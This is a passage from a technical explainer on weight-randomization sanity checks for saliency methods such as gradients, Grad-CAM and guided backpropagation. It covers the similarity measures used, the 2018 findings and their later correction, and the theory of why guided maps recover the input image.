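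|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Gaussian mask | −0.00049 | 0.00032 | −0.0016 | 0.00027 |
| Integrated gradients and Gaussian mask | 0.00084 | 0.00059 | 0.0048 | 0.00018 |
| Gradient × input and Gaussian mask | 0.00081 | 0.00099 | −0.0024 | 0.00023 |
| Two uniform masks | 0.00016 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.00076 |
| Two Gaussian masks | 0.00018 | 0.00043 | −0.0013 | 0.00023 |

Nearly all the values are close to zero. The exception is the HOG similarity of 0.078 between two masks drawn from a uniform distribution, which the paper does not explain. It suggests that a HOG similarity just under 0.1 may not indicate any real resemblance between two maps.

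The calibration shows that none of the four measures is high for every pair of images. Two maps with an SSIM of 0.6 have something in common that a map and pure noise do not.

It establishes little more than that. For Spearman correlation, the result practically follows from the definition, since any map has an expected correlation of zero with independent noise. A map of 299 × 299 pixels has 89,401 scores, one per pixel, so correlations due to chance have a standard deviation of about 0.003. Averaging over 50 images reduces that to about 0.0005, roughly the size of the figures in the table.

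Noise is also the wrong comparison for most of the maps in the test, because the two maps come from the same photograph and architecture, and either can make them alike without the trained weights. Chance correlations also vary more between smooth maps. Grad-CAM maps for a VGG network have only 14 × 14 cells before enlargement, so even if the cells were independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, some twenty times that of the pixel-level maps. Neighbouring cells tend to have similar scores, which raises the standard deviation further. Adebayo and colleagues did not report a calibration for Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, so readers can't tell from the table what two unrelated maps from those methods would score.

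### The missing pass mark

Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any of the four measures in their 2018 paper. They say that if a method depends on the weights, its maps should differ "substantially" between the trained and the random network. They decided which methods met that standard by looking at the curves and the pictures.

Grad-CAM's result shows how much judgement went into deciding which methods passed. Its SSIM curve lies at the top of the plot with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so by this measure its maps were among those that changed least. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" nevertheless lists Grad-CAM as passing and the other two as failing. No single SSIM cut-off could cleanly separate curves this close together, so the verdict must rest on the other measures or on how the maps look.

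In an erratum, Adebayo and colleagues withdrew their claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to randomization but said the paper's findings were unchanged. One reason they gave was that the method's map for a fully random network still looks a lot like the input. However, the test as they defined it compares the maps from the trained and randomized networks, not a map with the input.

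Later researchers have had to choose their own standards. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats correlations below 0.5 as "large variations" and gives no reason for that number. *SUNY* (2023) reports that both versions of its new saliency method pass, based on maps for one example image. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, and interprets lower scores as a sign of more trustworthy explanations. This is risky because Binder and colleagues proved that maps of pure noise can have very low SSIM.

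*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of saliency maps for time series, gives each method a single score, the SSIM averaged over all images and all stages of the cascade, negated so that higher is better. This makes methods easy to compare but hides the stage at which the map changed. A map that stays identical for the first half of the stages and then drops to an SSIM of 0 scores −0.5, the same as a map with an SSIM of 0.5 throughout.

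At the other extreme, any change counts as a pass. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps of all the methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree, and concluded that all of them pass the binary test of sensitivity to the weights. Binder and colleagues also think the similarity score should only be used to test whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This avoids drawing an arbitrary line, and an edge detector would still fail. But it makes the test very easy, since a method would pass even if its maps changed too little for anyone to notice.

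*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) shows how far the measures can diverge on the same maps. The study introduces a small classifier for medical images that scores 196 patches of each image as part of its normal computation, and these scores serve as a built-in saliency map. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the maps from before and after for 28 images, four from each of seven datasets. Top-10% overlap is the share of the highest-scoring tenth of patches that the two maps have in common, which would be about 0.10 for unrelated maps. RISE is a saliency method that hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

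| Method | Cosine similarity | Spearman correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

By cosine similarity, RISE maps hardly changed and integrated gradients maps changed the most. By top-10% overlap, the order of these four methods is reversed. Angelakis calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, but the last two columns don't support that.

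Cosine similarity is misleading here because it compares the raw scores without subtracting their mean. The maps (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rank three patches in opposite orders, so their Spearman correlation is −1, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. Any two positive, nearly flat maps will have a cosine similarity close to 1. Angelakis therefore warns against relying on cosine similarity alone and takes the low rank correlation and chance-level overlap as evidence that the built-in map depends on the weights.

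Efficient MPRT, the variant by Hedström and colleagues that uses only the trained and the fully random network, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy *ξ*, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins:

$$\xi(E) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(E_{\text{random}}) - \xi(E_{\text{trained}})}{\xi(E_{\text{trained}})}$$

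Here *p*ᵢ is the share of scores in bin *i*. A positive *q* means that the map became more complex when the network was randomized, which is the expected result for a faithful method under Efficient MPRT. Computing *q* requires no similarity measure or separate normalization, but *q* depends on the number of bins and doesn't measure where the scores are in the image. If the bins are narrow enough to separate all the scores, the two signed maps in the five-pixel example have the same entropy. *q* is then exactly 0, indicating no change in complexity, even though four of the five scores have changed sign.

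A more informative pass mark would need a reference point for each method. One option is to train the same architecture again from a different random start and measure how similar the two trained networks' maps are. If that similarity is 0.9 and the similarity between a trained network's maps and a random network's is 0.88, the maps barely reflect the training. If the trained and random networks' maps have a similarity of only 0.3, most of the agreement between the two trained networks' maps depends on training.

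## What did the original experiments find for gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM?

In the first of their two 2018 papers, Adebayo and colleagues concluded that random and trained networks give similar saliency maps, including gradient maps. But in the second, gradients and Grad-CAM both passed the test. They gave no explicit verdict on SmoothGrad in either paper.

### The workshop paper

The first paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, appeared at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3 on ImageNet and two small networks on MNIST, a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers. The methods were gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The researchers chose these methods because they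 were easy to implement and needed little time or memory. They did not test Grad-CAM on its own.

They used 200 images per dataset. The ImageNet images came from ten very different classes, ranging from banjo to scuba diving, and the MNIST images were a random sample of test digits. Inception v3 started with an accuracy of 97% on the kind of photographs they used. They ran both cascading randomization from the top and independent randomization, and averaged the Spearman correlation over the 200 images. These were correlations between absolute maps, as Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, pointed out in a reply. (They are two of the three inventors of integrated gradients.)

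The guided methods showed no change in these runs. For gradients and integrated gradients, the correlation fell at first, but Adebayo and colleagues then saw "a remarkable consistency" as they randomized more of the network, particularly the middle blocks. Considering all the methods together, they concluded that networks with random weights produce maps that are visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks.

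One sentence in the results fits this conclusion poorly. According to it, the "input-output gradient", presumably the plain gradient, changed more than any other method as the randomization approached the lower layers. The gradient's correlation therefore fell, levelled off and fell again. The gradient was already the most sensitive method in the workshop paper, although the conclusion does not distinguish it from the other methods.

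To explain the similarity, the researchers split the network into a lower part *g* with weights *γ* and an upper part *f* with weights *θ*, and conjectured that

$$S(x) = f\big(g(x;\gamma);\,\theta\big), \qquad E(x) \propto h\big(g(x;\gamma)\big)$$

Here *h* stands for the saliency method's computation. The second formula doesn't contain *θ*, so randomizing the upper layers would leave the map unchanged. They add that the lower layers may respond to an image in much the same way with random weights as with trained ones, because the architecture determines much of their response. As evidence, they cite Alain and Bengio, who trained a linear classifier on the features of an untrained convolutional network and got only 2% of MNIST digits wrong.

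### Why gradient maps can lose their signs but keep their shape

For gradient maps, the conjecture is about half right, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the top layer multiplies features *F*ₖ(*x*) by weights *v*ₖ and adds them up. The gradient at pixel *i* is then

$$E_i = \sum_k v_k\, J_{ki}, \qquad J_{ki} = \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The layers below determine every *J*. Now replace the *v*ₖ with independent random numbers that have mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. Over many draws,

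$$\text{mean}(E_i) = 0, \qquad \text{mean}(E_i^2) = \sigma^2 \sum_k J_{ki}^2$$

The sign of a pixel's score is now random, but its typical size still depends on the trained layers. For example, if two features have derivatives of 3 and −4 at a pixel on the bird, and 0.3 and 0.4 at a pixel in the background, the typical sizes of the scores are 5*σ* and 0.5*σ*. The bird will therefore usually stay brighter than the background.

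With thousands of features, the signed correlation should therefore drop to about zero at stage 1, while the absolute correlation should stay well above zero. The absolute map depends largely on the lower layers, as the researchers conjectured, while the signed map also depends on *θ*.

Once every layer is random, there are no trained features left to preserve the shape. The structure of a convolutional network can still make edges visible, however. In their second paper, Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum over all positions. If *a* is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, the gradient away from the border is

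$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{u} a_u\, w_{up}$$

The sum runs over the nine units *u* that take pixel *p* as an input, and *w*ᵤₚ is the filter weight by which unit *u* multiplies that pixel. The gradient at a pixel thus depends only on the filter and on which of the nearby units are active. In an evenly lit area, either all of them are active or none are, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, only some of them may be active.

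For example, a row of six pixels, (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5), has an edge between pixels 3 and 4. Each unit multiplies a pixel by the first weight and its right-hand neighbour by the second, then adds the products.

| Filter | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| (−2, 1) | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two filters are exact opposites, but both of their maps stand out at the edge. The third filter's map does not, because all its units are active. A layer with dozens of random filters will probably include some that detect a given edge.

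Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. One reviewer of their submission called the analysis "rather hand wavy" and doubted that edges had to appear. Another objected that a one-layer convolutional network is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a map that shows edges may describe it correctly. That is a good objection for this small network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a deep network learned, since the edges appear with untrained filters too.

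### The NeurIPS paper

The second paper, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", appeared at NeurIPS. Adebayo and colleagues again used Inception v3 on ImageNet, but trained the two small networks on Fashion-MNIST as well as MNIST. They also added gradient × input and Grad-CAM to the methods they tested.

The pre-trained Inception v3 had a top-5 accuracy of 93.9%, meaning that the correct class was among its five highest logits for 93.9% of images. The researchers trained the small networks for 20,000 iterations and report a test accuracy of 99.2% for the convolutional network and 98.7% for the perceptron. They give only one figure for each architecture, almost certainly for MNIST, since small networks usually do several percentage points worse on Fashion-MNIST. They describe the perceptron as having layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units before the ten outputs, but the plots show three hidden layers,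 so the description may be missing one.

All these networks performed well before randomization, so they had learned something that the test could remove. The researchers compared maps using the four measures described earlier, rather than absolute Spearman correlation alone.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* states that the gradient map "is sensitive to model parameters", but doesn't give a number in the text. The clearest numerical evidence is in a figure caption, according to which the signed correlations for gradients, integrated gradients and gradient × input coincide on Inception v3. The text reports that the signed correlations for integrated gradients and gradient × input go to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. The signed correlation for gradients must therefore do the same, as the calculation above predicts.

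The signed correlation on Inception v3 therefore cannot explain why only one of the three methods clearly passed. The difference must come from the pictures and the other measures. In the maps for integrated gradients and gradient × input, the bird remained recognizable after the researchers randomized several blocks, and they did not list either method as a pass or a fail.

### How the verdict on gradients changed

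Several things changed between the two papers:

- **Signs.** The workshop correlations ignored them. The NeurIPS paper has both signed and absolute correlations and maps.
- **Other measures.** SSIM and HOG similarity are new in the NeurIPS paper. Both use the positions of the scores.
- **The question.** The workshop paper makes one claim about saliency methods in general. The NeurIPS paper sorts them into those that pass, those that fail and those for which the pictures and the signed correlation disagree.

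Sundararajan and Taly argued in a reply that the workshop result came from two choices in the analysis, dropping the signs and including black pixels, which always score zero with integrated gradients and a black baseline. They tested only integrated gradients on MNIST, but thought the problems might affect other methods. Dropping the signs also affects gradient maps, but including black pixels does not affect them in the same way, because a black pixel can have a nonzero gradient. Adebayo and colleagues later said in a note added to the workshop paper that the NeurIPS paper subsumes it and addresses these concerns.

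The reviews suggest that restoring the signs does not fully explain why gradients passed. One reviewer, summarizing the draft by Adebayo and colleagues, already wrote that gradient and Grad-CAM maps change drastically once the first layer is random, while the maps from integrated gradients and some other methods stay very similar. If signed correlations had decided the result, integrated gradients should have been grouped with gradients and Grad-CAM. The same reviewer had to ask which rank correlation the draft used, and another welcomed additional methods and ImageNet results that came only after the reviews.

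So the more favourable verdict on gradients probably came at least partly from a change of emphasis. A correlation that drops, levels off above zero and drops again can count as "remarkable consistency" if you expected it to vanish, or as sensitivity if you compare it with guided backpropagation, whose maps seemed not to change at all.

Gradient maps clearly depend on the weights, since the formula for the gradient contains them. The size of the drop in similarity is less informative. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, and that noisy maps get very low SSIM scores for that reason alone. A low score for the gradient therefore reflects both the randomized weights and the noise.

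### What randomization does to a Grad-CAM map

A Grad-CAM map is the positive part of a sum of feature maps *A*ᵏ, weighted by importance numbers *α*ₖ. The feature maps come from the layers below the chosen layer and the weights from the layers above it, so cascading randomization changes them at different stages.

In Inception v3, the network averages each of the last feature maps over all *Z* positions and passes the averages to the top layer. The logit and the importance numbers are

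$$S = b + \sum_k v_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{v_k}{Z}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{v_k}{Z}$$

Apart from the constant factor, then, the importance numbers are simply the top layer's weights for that class. A cascade from the top has these effects:

1. Randomizing the top layer replaces every *v*ₖ, so all the importance numbers become random at once. The feature maps stay exactly as they were.
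2. Randomizing the next block, mixed_7c, changes the feature maps, because this block produces them. The importance numbers keep the random values from stage 1.
3. Each later stage changes what the random block receives as input, so the feature maps change again.

The small convolutional network has a fully connected layer between its last convolutional layer and its top layer, so the feature maps stay the same through the first two stages and change at the third. Independently randomizing a lower block in Inception v3 changes the feature maps but leaves the importance numbers at their trained values, which is the opposite of what happens in stage 1.

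How different the map looks after stage 1 depends on how much the feature maps overlap. Take a row of four cells and two feature maps, (0, 4, 2, 0) for a beak and (0, 0, 1, 3) for leaves:

| Importance numbers | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: (2, −1) | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Random: (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Random: (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Random: (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

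The bright patch can move to the leaves, spread out or disappear. Cell 1 stays blank in every row because neither feature map responds there. Binder and colleagues argue more generally that if the intact lower layers don't respond to part of an image, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should give that part a low score both before and after randomization. They demonstrated this on VGG-16 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the logit backwards through the layers. After they randomized everything above layer 12, areas such as a lake surface and grass still had little relevance.

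If both feature maps had responded only to the bird, the patch would have returned to the bird with any positive importance numbers. So a Grad-CAM map can depend entirely on the top layer's weights and still look much the same for some random draws of those weights.

### Grad-CAM's pass and its high SSIM

Adebayo and colleagues devote one sentence to Grad-CAM's result under cascading randomization, writing that they "also observe sensitivity" for its maps. The evidence is narrower than for gradients. Grad-CAM requires a convolutional layer, so they could not run it on the perceptron, and a reviewer noticed that it was missing from some of the supplementary figures. The main figure shows its maps for the junco on Inception v3.

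However, its maps changed much less by SSIM than the gradient's did, and about as little as those of the two guided methods that failed.

Part of the reason is that Grad-CAM maps are smooth. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) attributes the smoothness to averaging the derivatives over all positions. Enlarging the map should make it smoother still. For Inception v3, an 8 × 8 grid covers a 299 × 299 pixel image, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide. The SSIM window is only 5 pixels wide, so the part of a Grad-CAM map inside it is usually either flat or gently sloping.

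If the two patterns in a window are unrelated, their covariance is zero and SSIM's second factor becomes

$$s = \frac{k}{\operatorname{var}(A) + \operatorname{var}(B) + k}$$

Binder and colleagues use this expression to show that noise gets a low SSIM, because a large variance makes the fraction small. It works the other way for smooth maps. With the usual SSIM settings and scores from −1 to 1, *k* is 0.0036. The factor then has these values for two unrelated patterns:

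| Type of map in the window | Variance of each map | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Slope that rises by 1 over one cell | 0.0015 | 0.55 |
| Slope that rises by 0.5 over one cell | 0.0004 | 0.83 |

Even if the two gentler slopes run in opposite directions, the factor is still 0.66. For maps this smooth, the constant *k* largely determines the result.

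That leaves the first factor, which is close to zero where one map is bright and the other is blank. But windows that are blank in both maps score 1, so the background of a Grad-CAM map can raise the SSIM even if the bright patch has changed. A high SSIM is still some evidence of stability, because it means the two maps have similar brightness over much of the image, but it isn't comparable with the SSIM of a speckled gradient map.

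Another possibility is that a saliency map can change visibly even when its SSIM seems high. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) uses a scale based on how similar people found images of different quality. On that scale, an SSIM between 0.5 and 0.88 means "poor" similarity, and only 0.99 or more is "excellent". Sriram and Conati count any method that scores below 0.99 as sensitive to the layer being tested. By this standard, Grad-CAM could pass the test even with a curve at the top of the plot, but the guided methods beside it might pass too. The scale also comes from judgements of ordinary images, and people may judge blurry heatmaps differently.

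Grad-CAM's formula makes its maps depend on the top layer, but the 2018 paper has too few pictures to show whether a person would usually notice the change when that layer is randomized.

### What the papers report about SmoothGrad

The workshop paper already lists SmoothGrad among the methods tested, and the cascading figure in the NeurIPS paper has a row for it, labelled "Gradient-SG", with maps of the junco for all 17 stages. But Adebayo and colleagues do not mention SmoothGrad when they discuss the results of cascading and independent randomization.

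"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that gradients "and its smoothgrad variant, undergo substantial changes" in the data randomization test, which compares a network trained on the true labels with one trained on shuffled labels. Both networks have trained weights, so the result shows that SmoothGrad maps changed when a network learned something different. It doesn't show how they change when the weights are random.

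The paper's summary also leaves SmoothGrad's result unclear. It lists gradients and Grad-CAM as passing both tests, and guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as failing. The summary states that "in the other cases" the visual impression and the rank correlation disagree. Read literally, this includes SmoothGrad, but the researchers describe that disagreement only for integrated gradients and gradient × input. A reviewer had asked which methods the researchers would recommend, but the published paper doesn't answer the question.

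There are good theoretical reasons to expect SmoothGrad maps to depend on the weights. In a linear model, the gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the input, so SmoothGrad returns the weights themselves and passes exactly as the gradient does. If only the top layer of a deep network is random, a SmoothGrad score is

$$E_{\text{SG},i} = \sum_k v_k\, \bar J_{ki}$$

where the bar stands for the average over the noisy copies. The same argument applies as for gradients: the signs become random, while the typical sizes still depend on the trained layers below.

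However, SmoothGrad's absolute maps may well look more stable than the plain gradient's. Speckle lowers the gradient's SSIM and makes the remaining outline harder to see, and averaging removes much of it. In the one-layer network with a random filter, Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps also look like the output of an edge detector. Someone who cites the 2018 paper as evidence that SmoothGrad passes the weight randomization test is therefore relying on their own reading of the figures or on the result of the shuffled-label test.

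## Why did guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail, and was the failure complete?

Guided backpropagation maps barely change when the upper layers of a network are randomized, but they do change when the lower layers are. The 2018 paper reported no change, at least partly because of a programming bug. The bug also affected the Guided Grad-CAM maps, and the evidence against that method is much weaker than the evidence against guided backpropagation.

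### The original claim

Adebayo and colleagues wrote that under cascading randomization, both guided methods "show no change regardless of model degradation", on every architecture and dataset. They made a slightly weaker claim for independent randomization, describing the maps as "almost unchanged" whichever layer was randomized.

One example of the failure comes from medicine. Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to predict children's ages in months from bone X-rays, using several thousand images from a Radiological Society of North America contest. They kept the network's standard settings except for the error measure, which mixed absolute and squared errors. They then re-initialized all its weights, biases and other variables, and compared guided backpropagation maps of the same X-ray from before and after. They called the two maps "virtually indistinguishable", so a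 doctor who saw only one could not have told whether it came from the trained network or the re-initialized one.

### The bug and the correction

Taken literally, the claim of no change can't be right once the bottom layer is random. The last step of guided backpropagation multiplies whatever arrives at the bottom layer by that layer's filters. The map is therefore a sum of bottom-layer filters, each placed somewhere on the image:

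$$E_{\text{gbp}}(x) = \sum_j u_j\, r_j, \qquad u_j \ge 0$$

Here *r*ⱼ is a filter at one position and *u*ⱼ is the value that arrives there after the method has discarded negative values. Replacing the trained filters with random ones changes the patterns being added up, so the result may look similar but won't be identical.

In 2018, a reviewer of the submission by Adebayo and colleagues asked whether the implementation was correct, because the draft described guided backpropagation as setting activations to zero instead of gradients. The published paper describes the method correctly. But when Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) ran the test for *When Explanations Lie*, their guided backpropagation maps differed from the published ones. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the maps of both guided methods identical for early layers, but they do not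 describe the bug further.

Adebayo and colleagues then published an erratum in their code repository, along with a notebook that reruns the test for guided backpropagation on Inception v3. They also updated the preprint in November 2020. They withdrew the claim of complete invariance but maintain that the method is invariant to the weights of the higher layers. They report that randomizing the lower layers distorts the map.

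The main figure changed too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that reprints a later version of it, describes the guided backpropagation map as getting noisier while its edges stay clear all the way to the fully random network. The textbook adds that earlier versions of the paper had significantly different and more extreme results. For guided backpropagation, the revision comes to this:

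| | 2018 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Upper layers random | No change | Still no visible dependence on these layers |
| Lower layers random too | No change | Distorted |
| All layers random | No change | Noisier, but with clear edges and still similar to the input image |
| Verdict | Fail | Fail |

So the researchers narrowed the claim from all the weights to those of the higher layers and still concluded that the methods fail. That conclusion is defensible because the top layer determines which class gets the highest logit, and a map that doesn't depend on that layer can't explain why the network chose one class over another. But the corrected result no longer supports the stronger claim, still common in summaries, that guided backpropagation maps are independent of the model.

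The erratum does not mention the bone-age example. That comparison used a fully random network, which is exactly where the bug would matter. If the same code produced the two maps, they were more alike than they should have been. The Inception v3 rerun is therefore safer to use as evidence, with the bone-age example as an illustration.

The narrower claim has held up on another network. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a follow-up led by Adebayo, randomized VGG-16 from the top layer down and found guided backpropagation, along with several other methods that change the backward pass, "visually and quantitatively invariant to higher layer parameters".

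### One hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer is enough to see why the upper layers matter so little. Let the logit be

$$S(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r_j \cdot x)$$

where *r*ⱼ is a filter and *v*ⱼ is the top-layer weight that goes with it. Call a filter active if *r*ⱼ·*x* is positive. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps are then

$$E_{\text{grad}} = \sum_{\text{active}} v_j\, r_j, \qquad E_{\text{gbp}} = \sum_{\text{active}} \max(v_j, 0)\, r_j$$

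Now randomize only the top layer by drawing each *v*ⱼ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The same filters stay active, because that depends only on the image and the bottom layer. As shown earlier, the positive and negative weights in the gradient cancel to a mean of zero. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, and the ones that remain have nothing to cancel them:

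$$\text{mean}\big(\max(v_j, 0)\big) = \int_0^\infty \frac{v}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-v^2/2\sigma^2}\, dv = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\sigma$$

$$\text{mean}(E_{\text{gbp}}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \sum_{\text{active}} r_j$$

The mean map is the sum of the active filters, scaled by a constant, so it doesn't depend on anything the top layer learned. Each random draw gives this fixed pattern plus noise.

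To see how alike two draws are, suppose first that the active filters are orthogonal and equally long. The cosine similarity of the two maps then depends only on the clipped weights. Write these as *u*ⱼ for the first draw and *u*′ⱼ for the second. They are independent, so the mean of their product is the product of their means, *σ*²/2π. The mean of *u*ⱼ² is *σ*²/2, because clipping removes half of the distribution. With many active filters,

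$$\cos(E_{\text{gbp}}, E'_{\text{gbp}}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2/2\pi}{\sigma^2/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

For the gradient, the same calculation gives 0.

In the actual test, one of the two maps comes from trained weights. For orthogonal filters, the similarity can then range from 0 to 1/√π (about 0.56). It is highest when the trained weights of the active filters are all positive and equal.

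### Why the similarity is usually higher

A cosine similarity of 0.32 is still far from "no change". But active filters are rarely orthogonal, since they all respond positively to the same image and so all lean towards it to some extent. If *n* filters are active and each pair has a cosine similarity of *c*, the similarity between the maps from two random draws becomes

$$\cos(E_{\text{gbp}}, E'_{\text{gbp}}) \approx \frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{\pi + (n-1)\,c}$$

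With 100 active filters, it takes very little overlap to make the maps alike:

| Cosine similarity between filters | Cosine similarity between maps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |

For example, the two-pixel image *x* = (2, 1) activates all four of the filters (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| | Top-layer weights | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
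| Trained | (2, −1, 1, −2) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Random | (−1, 1, −2, 1) | (−2, −2) | (1, 0) |

Each filter's random weight has the opposite sign from its trained weight, so the trained guided backpropagation map uses the first and third filters, while the random map uses the second and fourth. Yet both maps are brightest at pixel 1, as is the image, and their cosine similarity is 0.95, compared with −0.95 for the gradient maps.

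Additional layers also make the maps more alike, because guided backpropagation discards negative values at every ReLU on the way down. Suppose two backward signals have a cosine similarity of *ρ* when they arrive at a wide layer, and that layer's weights behave like independent random numbers with mean zero. After the next clipping, the similarity is

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)}{\pi}$$

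Starting from *ρ* = 0, the first step gives 1/π again. Every further step increases it:

| ReLU layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

VGG-16 has 15 ReLU layers, so clipping alone would make the maps from two random top layers very similar, even if the filters did not overlap. Real networks have both clipping and filter overlap.

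Clipping also explains why the lower layers matter more. A change in the top layer passes through many rounds of clipping before it reaches the pixels, while a change in the bottom layer replaces the filters that make up the map, with no clipping afterward.

### Input recovery

If the active filters all have a positive dot product with the image, their sum should look like the image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a version of this for a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected top layer, with all weights drawn independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution. If there are enough filters, the guided backpropagation map for any logit is approximately the input image, while the gradient map is approximately random noise.

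The proof idea is easy to follow for a single patch of the image. A random filter is equally likely to point in any direction, and the ReLU keeps only those that respond positively to the patch. Anything in these filters that is perpendicular to the patch cancels on average, and what remains points along the patch. Since guided backpropagation also keeps only positive top-layer weights, the contributions add up instead of cancelling. (The average contribution has the same length for every patch, bright or faint, so strictly speaking the method recovers an image with its local contrast evened out.)

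The number of filters needed depends on their size. For filters with *p* weights and an error of *ε*, Nie and colleagues give an upper bound that grows like *p*/*ε*². For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, *p* is 27, and on the order of 1,000 filters suffice for an error below 0.1. If each filter covered a whole colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, *p* would be 268,203 and the bound would be in the tens of millions. They therefore attribute the crisp pictures to the small filters of convolutional networks, together with the clipping.

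Most networks have far fewer filters in the bottom layer than that. The small MNIST network in the 2018 experiments has 32, with 25 weights each, so a random version of it would recover any one patch quite noisily. But each pixel lies in up to 25 overlapping patches, which should average out part of the noise. The erratum and the textbook also describe a noisy but recognizable picture of the input for the fully random Inception v3.

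Nie and colleagues extend the result in several directions:

- **Pooling.** A max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest response in each small area, leaves the behaviour of gradient and guided backpropagation maps essentially unchanged. It matters a lot for DeconvNet, an older method that discards negative values on the way back but doesn't check whether each ReLU was active. Without pooling, DeconvNet gives noise in the random network. With it, DeconvNet also partially recovers the image.
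- **Depth.** In a deep network with random weights, the signal that arrives at the bottom layer is again approximately normal with mean zero before the last clipping, so the one-layer argument still applies.
- **Training.** Trained bottom-layer filters no longer point in all directions. Many of them detect edges, so a patch without an edge activates few of them and mostly drops out of the map. Higher layers filter out further patches. The result is a partial recovery of the image.

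The extension to trained networks matters most for the test but is the least rigorous. Nie and colleagues argue that the upper layers of a trained VGG-16 hardly affect the map by showing that two units in its first fully connected layer have very similar weight histograms. But two units with the same histogram can still attach their large weights to quite different features, so the argument also depends on the clipping, which leaves a positive average that the two units share. The pictures are more convincing. On a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided backpropagation maps for the top class and two randomly chosen classes look almost the same, while the gradient maps differ greatly.

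Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This follows from the theorem for a random network, but the claim goes a bit too far for a trained one, because the trained filters determine which parts of the image appear in the map. By their own account, randomizing the whole network should change the map from selected edges to a fuller picture of the input, though someone comparing the two maps by eye may still see the same object in both.

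This is also why the maps resemble the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues blanked out everything in an image except its edges and found that the guided maps looked much the same. The network may rely more on other features than on edges. Sixt and colleagues cite work by Geirhos and others in which convolutional networks misclassified an image of a cat with the texture of an elephant.

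### Convergence to a single pattern

Sixt and colleagues looked at a wider family of methods that replace the derivative with some other quantity on the way back. Several of them, including one common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass back only positive contributions. At each layer, such a method multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. The whole backward pass is then a product of non-negative matrices, and the researchers prove that a long enough product of this kind converges to a matrix of rank 1:

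$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^{T}, \qquad (c\,\gamma^{T})\,v = (\gamma \cdot v)\,c$$

The signal *v* from the upper layers only determines the number that multiplies a fixed pattern *c*. Normalizing the map removes that number's magnitude, so at most its sign affects the result.

For example, let every layer use the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let the two starting signals be the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

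| Layers | First signal | Second signal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
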